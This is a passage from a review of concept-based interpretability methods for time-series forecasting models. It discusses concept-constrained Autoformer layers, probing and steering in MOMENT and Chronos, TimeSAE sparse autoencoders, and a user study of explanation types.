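Van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema (2024) tested a less strict version of the idea in *Enforcing Interpretability in Time Series Transformers*. They started from Autoformer, whose form of attention compares stretches of a series instead of single time steps. They divided part of its second encoder layer into three components and trained two of them to resemble a concept each. One concept is the hour of the day, and the other is the forecast of an autoregressive model, which is a weighted sum of past values. The third component was free to learn anything.

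Their loss is

L = 0.7 · (forecasting error) + 0.3 · (1 − average similarity to the concepts)

They measure the similarity between a component and a concept with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1. CKA calculates how similar each pair of examples is in the component's values and in the concept's values, then compares the two sets of similarities. It ignores rotation and scaling, so a component can score close to 1 for the hour of the day even if no single number in it tracks the hour.

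The components were attention heads in one version and slices of the feed-forward network's output in the other. The table gives the mean squared errors.

| Dataset | Concepts in attention | Concepts in feed-forward network | No concepts | Autoregressive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.231 | 0.207 | 0.280 | 0.497 |
| Traffic | 0.642 | 0.393 | 0.619 | 0.420 |
| Weather | 0.290 | 0.271 | 0.269 | 0.006 |
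| Illness | 3.586 | 3.661 | 3.405 | 1.027 |
| Exchange rates | 0.195 | 0.155 | 0.152 | 0.082 |
| Electricity transformer | 0.177 | 0.174 | 0.155 | 0.034 |

Van Sprang and colleagues describe performance as "mostly unaffected". Both versions did worse than the model without concepts on four of the six datasets, by 1% to 28%, and better on the electricity data. The 0.393 for traffic may be a misprint, because that model's mean absolute error is barely lower than the others'.

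The autoregressive model has the lowest error on four datasets. Its error of 0.006 on the weather dataset is about 1/25 of PatchTST's in the studies described earlier, so it may come from an easier version of the task. But if the comparison is fair, a forecaster could use the autoregressive model on those four datasets and read its weights directly.

On electricity data, the attention component meant to represent the hour of the day had a similarity of 0.99 to it, compared with 0.77 in the feed-forward version. The components meant to represent the autoregressive forecast reached only 0.58 and 0.61. The model therefore represents the hour clearly and the autoregressive forecast only partly.

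To test whether the model uses the hour, van Sprang and colleagues shifted the input timestamps by up to 23 hours, which made the forecasts worse. They then replaced only the hour component's activations with those computed from the correct timestamps. In the feed-forward version, this improved the forecasts for every shift and brought the error close to its original level, which is good evidence that the forecasts depend on that component. In the attention version, the same replacement made the forecasts worse for small shifts, even though the component's similarity to the hour was almost perfect. Similarity was therefore a poor guide to how the model used the component.

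Van Sprang and colleagues present the replacement as a way to avoid retraining when the data change. But it only works if someone knows the size of the shift, and they could then correct the timestamps before running the model.

A grid operator would recognise the hour of the day as a concept. An autoregressive forecast is easy to inspect, but it is a formula rather than a physical condition like overheating. Van Sprang and colleagues describe work by Ferfoglia and colleagues that uses concepts closer to an engineer's. It detects anomalies with logical formulas, such as one stating that the temperature should never exceed a threshold for more than a certain time. Checking the data against such a formula also produces the labels for the concept.

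### Information that bypasses the concepts

Experts rarely have a concept for everything that matters. Suppose a machine can fail from overheating or from a worn bearing, but the engineer's concepts cover only heat. A model restricted to those concepts will miss the bearing failures. Adding a path to the output that bypasses the concepts could catch these failures, but then a prediction may depend little on the concepts. If the heat concepts add 1 to a failure score and the other path adds 5, correcting the values of the heat concepts will hardly change the prediction.

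The free component in van Sprang and colleagues' model serves the same purpose. They removed the residual connection around the concept layer so that information couldn't bypass it, then examined what the free component contributed. It seemed to supply rapid fluctuations, such as a second, lower daily peak in electricity use. Examining the free component is more informative than leaving an unrestricted path unmonitored, but part of the forecast still isn't tied to any concept.

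Other information bypasses the layer. Autoformer's encoder discards the trend of the series, and the decoder handles it separately. The decoder also receives the timestamps of the steps it forecasts. The concepts therefore can't account for the whole forecast, even if every component matches its concept perfectly.

Information can also leak through the concepts themselves. Suppose a model outputs a number between 0 and 1 for overheating, and its forecasts would improve if the decoder also received the vibration level. The model could output 0.91 when vibration is low and 0.93 when it is high. An engineer would read both as "overheating", but the decoder could infer the vibration level from the difference. The concept loss would barely change, so joint training does little to prevent this. De Felice and colleagues' example avoids this leak for overheating, which is strictly 0 or 1, but not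 for thermal stress, which can take any value from zero upwards.

### Finding and steering concepts after training

For a model that somebody else has already trained, the remaining option is to search for concepts. Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, looked for trend and periodicity in the pretrained forecaster MOMENT. They generated many straight lines and sine waves, then trained a linear probe for each layer and each patch to tell the two kinds of series apart. They scored how well each location separated them with

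(μₛ − μ_c)² / (σₛ² + σ_c²)

where μ is the average for sine waves (s) or straight lines (c), and σ² is the variance. With averages of 5 and 1 and variances of 2, the score is 16/4 = 4. With averages of 3 and 2, it falls to 0.25.

The two kinds of series were easy to separate, but only in certain layers. The first and last patches were enough to tell a rising trend from a falling one, while recognising a sine wave required the whole series. No particular location separated large waves from small ones, perhaps because MOMENT rescales every series before processing it.

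Wiliński and colleagues then tried to steer the output. For each layer i, they subtracted the median activations for straight lines from those for sine waves, which gave a steering vector Sᵢ. They added it to the hidden states while the model processed a flat series:

hᵢ ← hᵢ + λSᵢ

One vector turned the flat series into a wave, a vector for trend made it slope upwards, and a mixture of the two produced a rising wave. The method also worked on Chronos, another pretrained model, and it turned recordings of normal heartbeats into ones that a classifier labelled abnormal. The method had to steer every token, because steering only one was not enough.

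The probes show that trend and periodicity are present in the hidden states, and steering shows that changing those states changes the output as expected. But the steering result is almost guaranteed in MOMENT. With λ set to 1, adding the difference between a typical wave and a typical line to the hidden states of a line gives roughly the hidden states of a wave, and the later layers push further in the same direction. The Chronos result is stronger evidence because a λ of about 0.1 was enough. Neither result shows that the models use the same directions when they forecast real data. A harder test would remove periodicity from the hidden states of an ordinary electricity series and check that the daily cycle disappears from the forecast while everything else stays the same.

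Trends and cycles are easy to recognise, but a doctor who wants to know about the onset of tachycardia needs more specific concepts. De Felice and colleagues make this criticism of forecasting models designed to split a series into trend and seasonality.

### Finding patterns without opening the model

The method of Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSAE*, doesn't look inside the forecaster at all. They train a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, on the input series and the forecaster's outputs. It describes each series x with a long list of numbers, most of them zero:

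c = σ(Mx + b)

Each row of M stands for a pattern, and σ sets weak matches to zero. A decoder rebuilds the series from the few active patterns. The training objective rewards reconstructing the series accurately, using few patterns, and keeping the forecaster's prediction the same when it receives the reconstruction instead of the original. Two further terms in the objective encourage the patterns to behave consistently when the researchers change or recombine them.

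To measure faithfulness, Oublal and colleagues switch off the relevant patterns, rebuild the series and record the squared change in the model's output. The table compares TimeSAE with integrated gradients and with the best of the other methods they tested.

| Dataset | Integrated gradients | Best other method | TimeSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats (ECG) | 0.92 | 1.86 | 1.78 |
| Physical activity | 0.89 | 2.05 | 2.15 |
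| Electricity transformer (ETTh1) | 1.00 | 1.90 | 2.12 |
| Electricity transformer (ETTh2) | 0.95 | 1.70 | 2.09 |
| Long jump | 0.91 | 1.89 | 1.86 |

TimeSAE comes first on three of the five datasets. However, a method can score higher by rebuilding series badly, because the score compares the model's output for the original series with its output for a series rebuilt without the patterns. Suppose the model predicts 10 for the original, 9 for a full reconstruction and 8 for a reconstruction without the patterns. The score is (10 − 8)² = 4, even though removing the patterns changed the prediction only from 9 to 8.

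A test on artificial data with known patterns is more convincing. Oublal and colleagues changed a pattern directly, for example by altering its shape or frequency, and recorded the effect on the model's output. They then made the corresponding change through TimeSAE. Across 200 such changes, the two rankings of effects had a correlation of 0.94. They also proved that two effects keep their order if the error in each estimate is less than half the gap between them. If the true effects are 0.5 and 0.2, estimates that are off by less than 0.15 can't reverse the order.

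Some of the other figures need checking. In a test of which training terms matter, the full method scores 0.741 for finding the known patterns and 2.12 for faithfulness on the artificial data. Elsewhere, the paper reports the same two scores for ETTh1, so one pair is probably a copying error.

TimeSAE can show that a pattern in the data affects a model's predictions, but not that the model has an internal variable for that pattern, because the method never examines the model's hidden states. A forecasting model might respond to a spike through hundreds of small adjustments, none of which represents a spike.

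The patterns also start out without names, and Oublal and colleagues match them to human concepts afterwards by training a classifier on labelled examples. They have published a dataset that could seriously test this approach. It contains body positions from 386 jumps by elite long jumpers, with experts' labels for phases such as take-off and for faults in technique. A coach would recognise those labels, but the match depends on a classifier added after training, so it doesn't guarantee that the model being explained uses the coach's concepts.

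### How people judge the explanations

Ultimately, a concept's users decide whether it is recognisable. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) tested eight kinds of explanation on 180 people with no background in machine learning. The participants saw pictures of birds and a network's predictions of their species. One group got no explanations, and each of the other eight groups got one kind. The participants then judged which pictures the network would classify correctly.

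Five of the methods produced heatmaps of important regions. People who saw these did not judge the network significantly better than people who saw no explanation. Two other methods did help. One, TCAV, measures how much a named concept such as stripes matters to the network, and the other shows how a picture would have to change for the network to give a different answer. On a scale from 0 to 9, participants rated the heatmaps 1.5 to 2.1 for usefulness and these two methods 7.4 and 7.2. Ratings of how understandable the explanations were did not differ significantly.

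Akula and Zhu use "attention" for any heatmap of important regions. Their heatmaps came from methods such as LIME and smoothed gradients, applied to a network with no attention layer, so despite its title the study did not test attention weights. The results suggest that showing people which regions mattered to a network's output may not help them predict its mistakes, and the same could easily be true of attention heatmaps. The results are weaker evidence that named concepts help, because explanations based on changing the picture also helped, and those don't name any concept.

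The participants were also not experts, and a bird is easier to recognise in a picture than kidney failure is in a week of laboratory results. A heatmap over a patient's record might help a doctor more than a heatmap over a bird helps a student, because the doctor knows what usually happens in the highlighted hours. It might also mislead her more, if she explains the highlighting with a medical reason that played no part in the model's prediction.

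Two experiments described earlier showed people attention weights. In one, the weights helped people finish a task faster, and in the other, they hid the networks' gender bias from them. Measuring speed or satisfaction is therefore a poor substitute for asking people to predict what the model will do.
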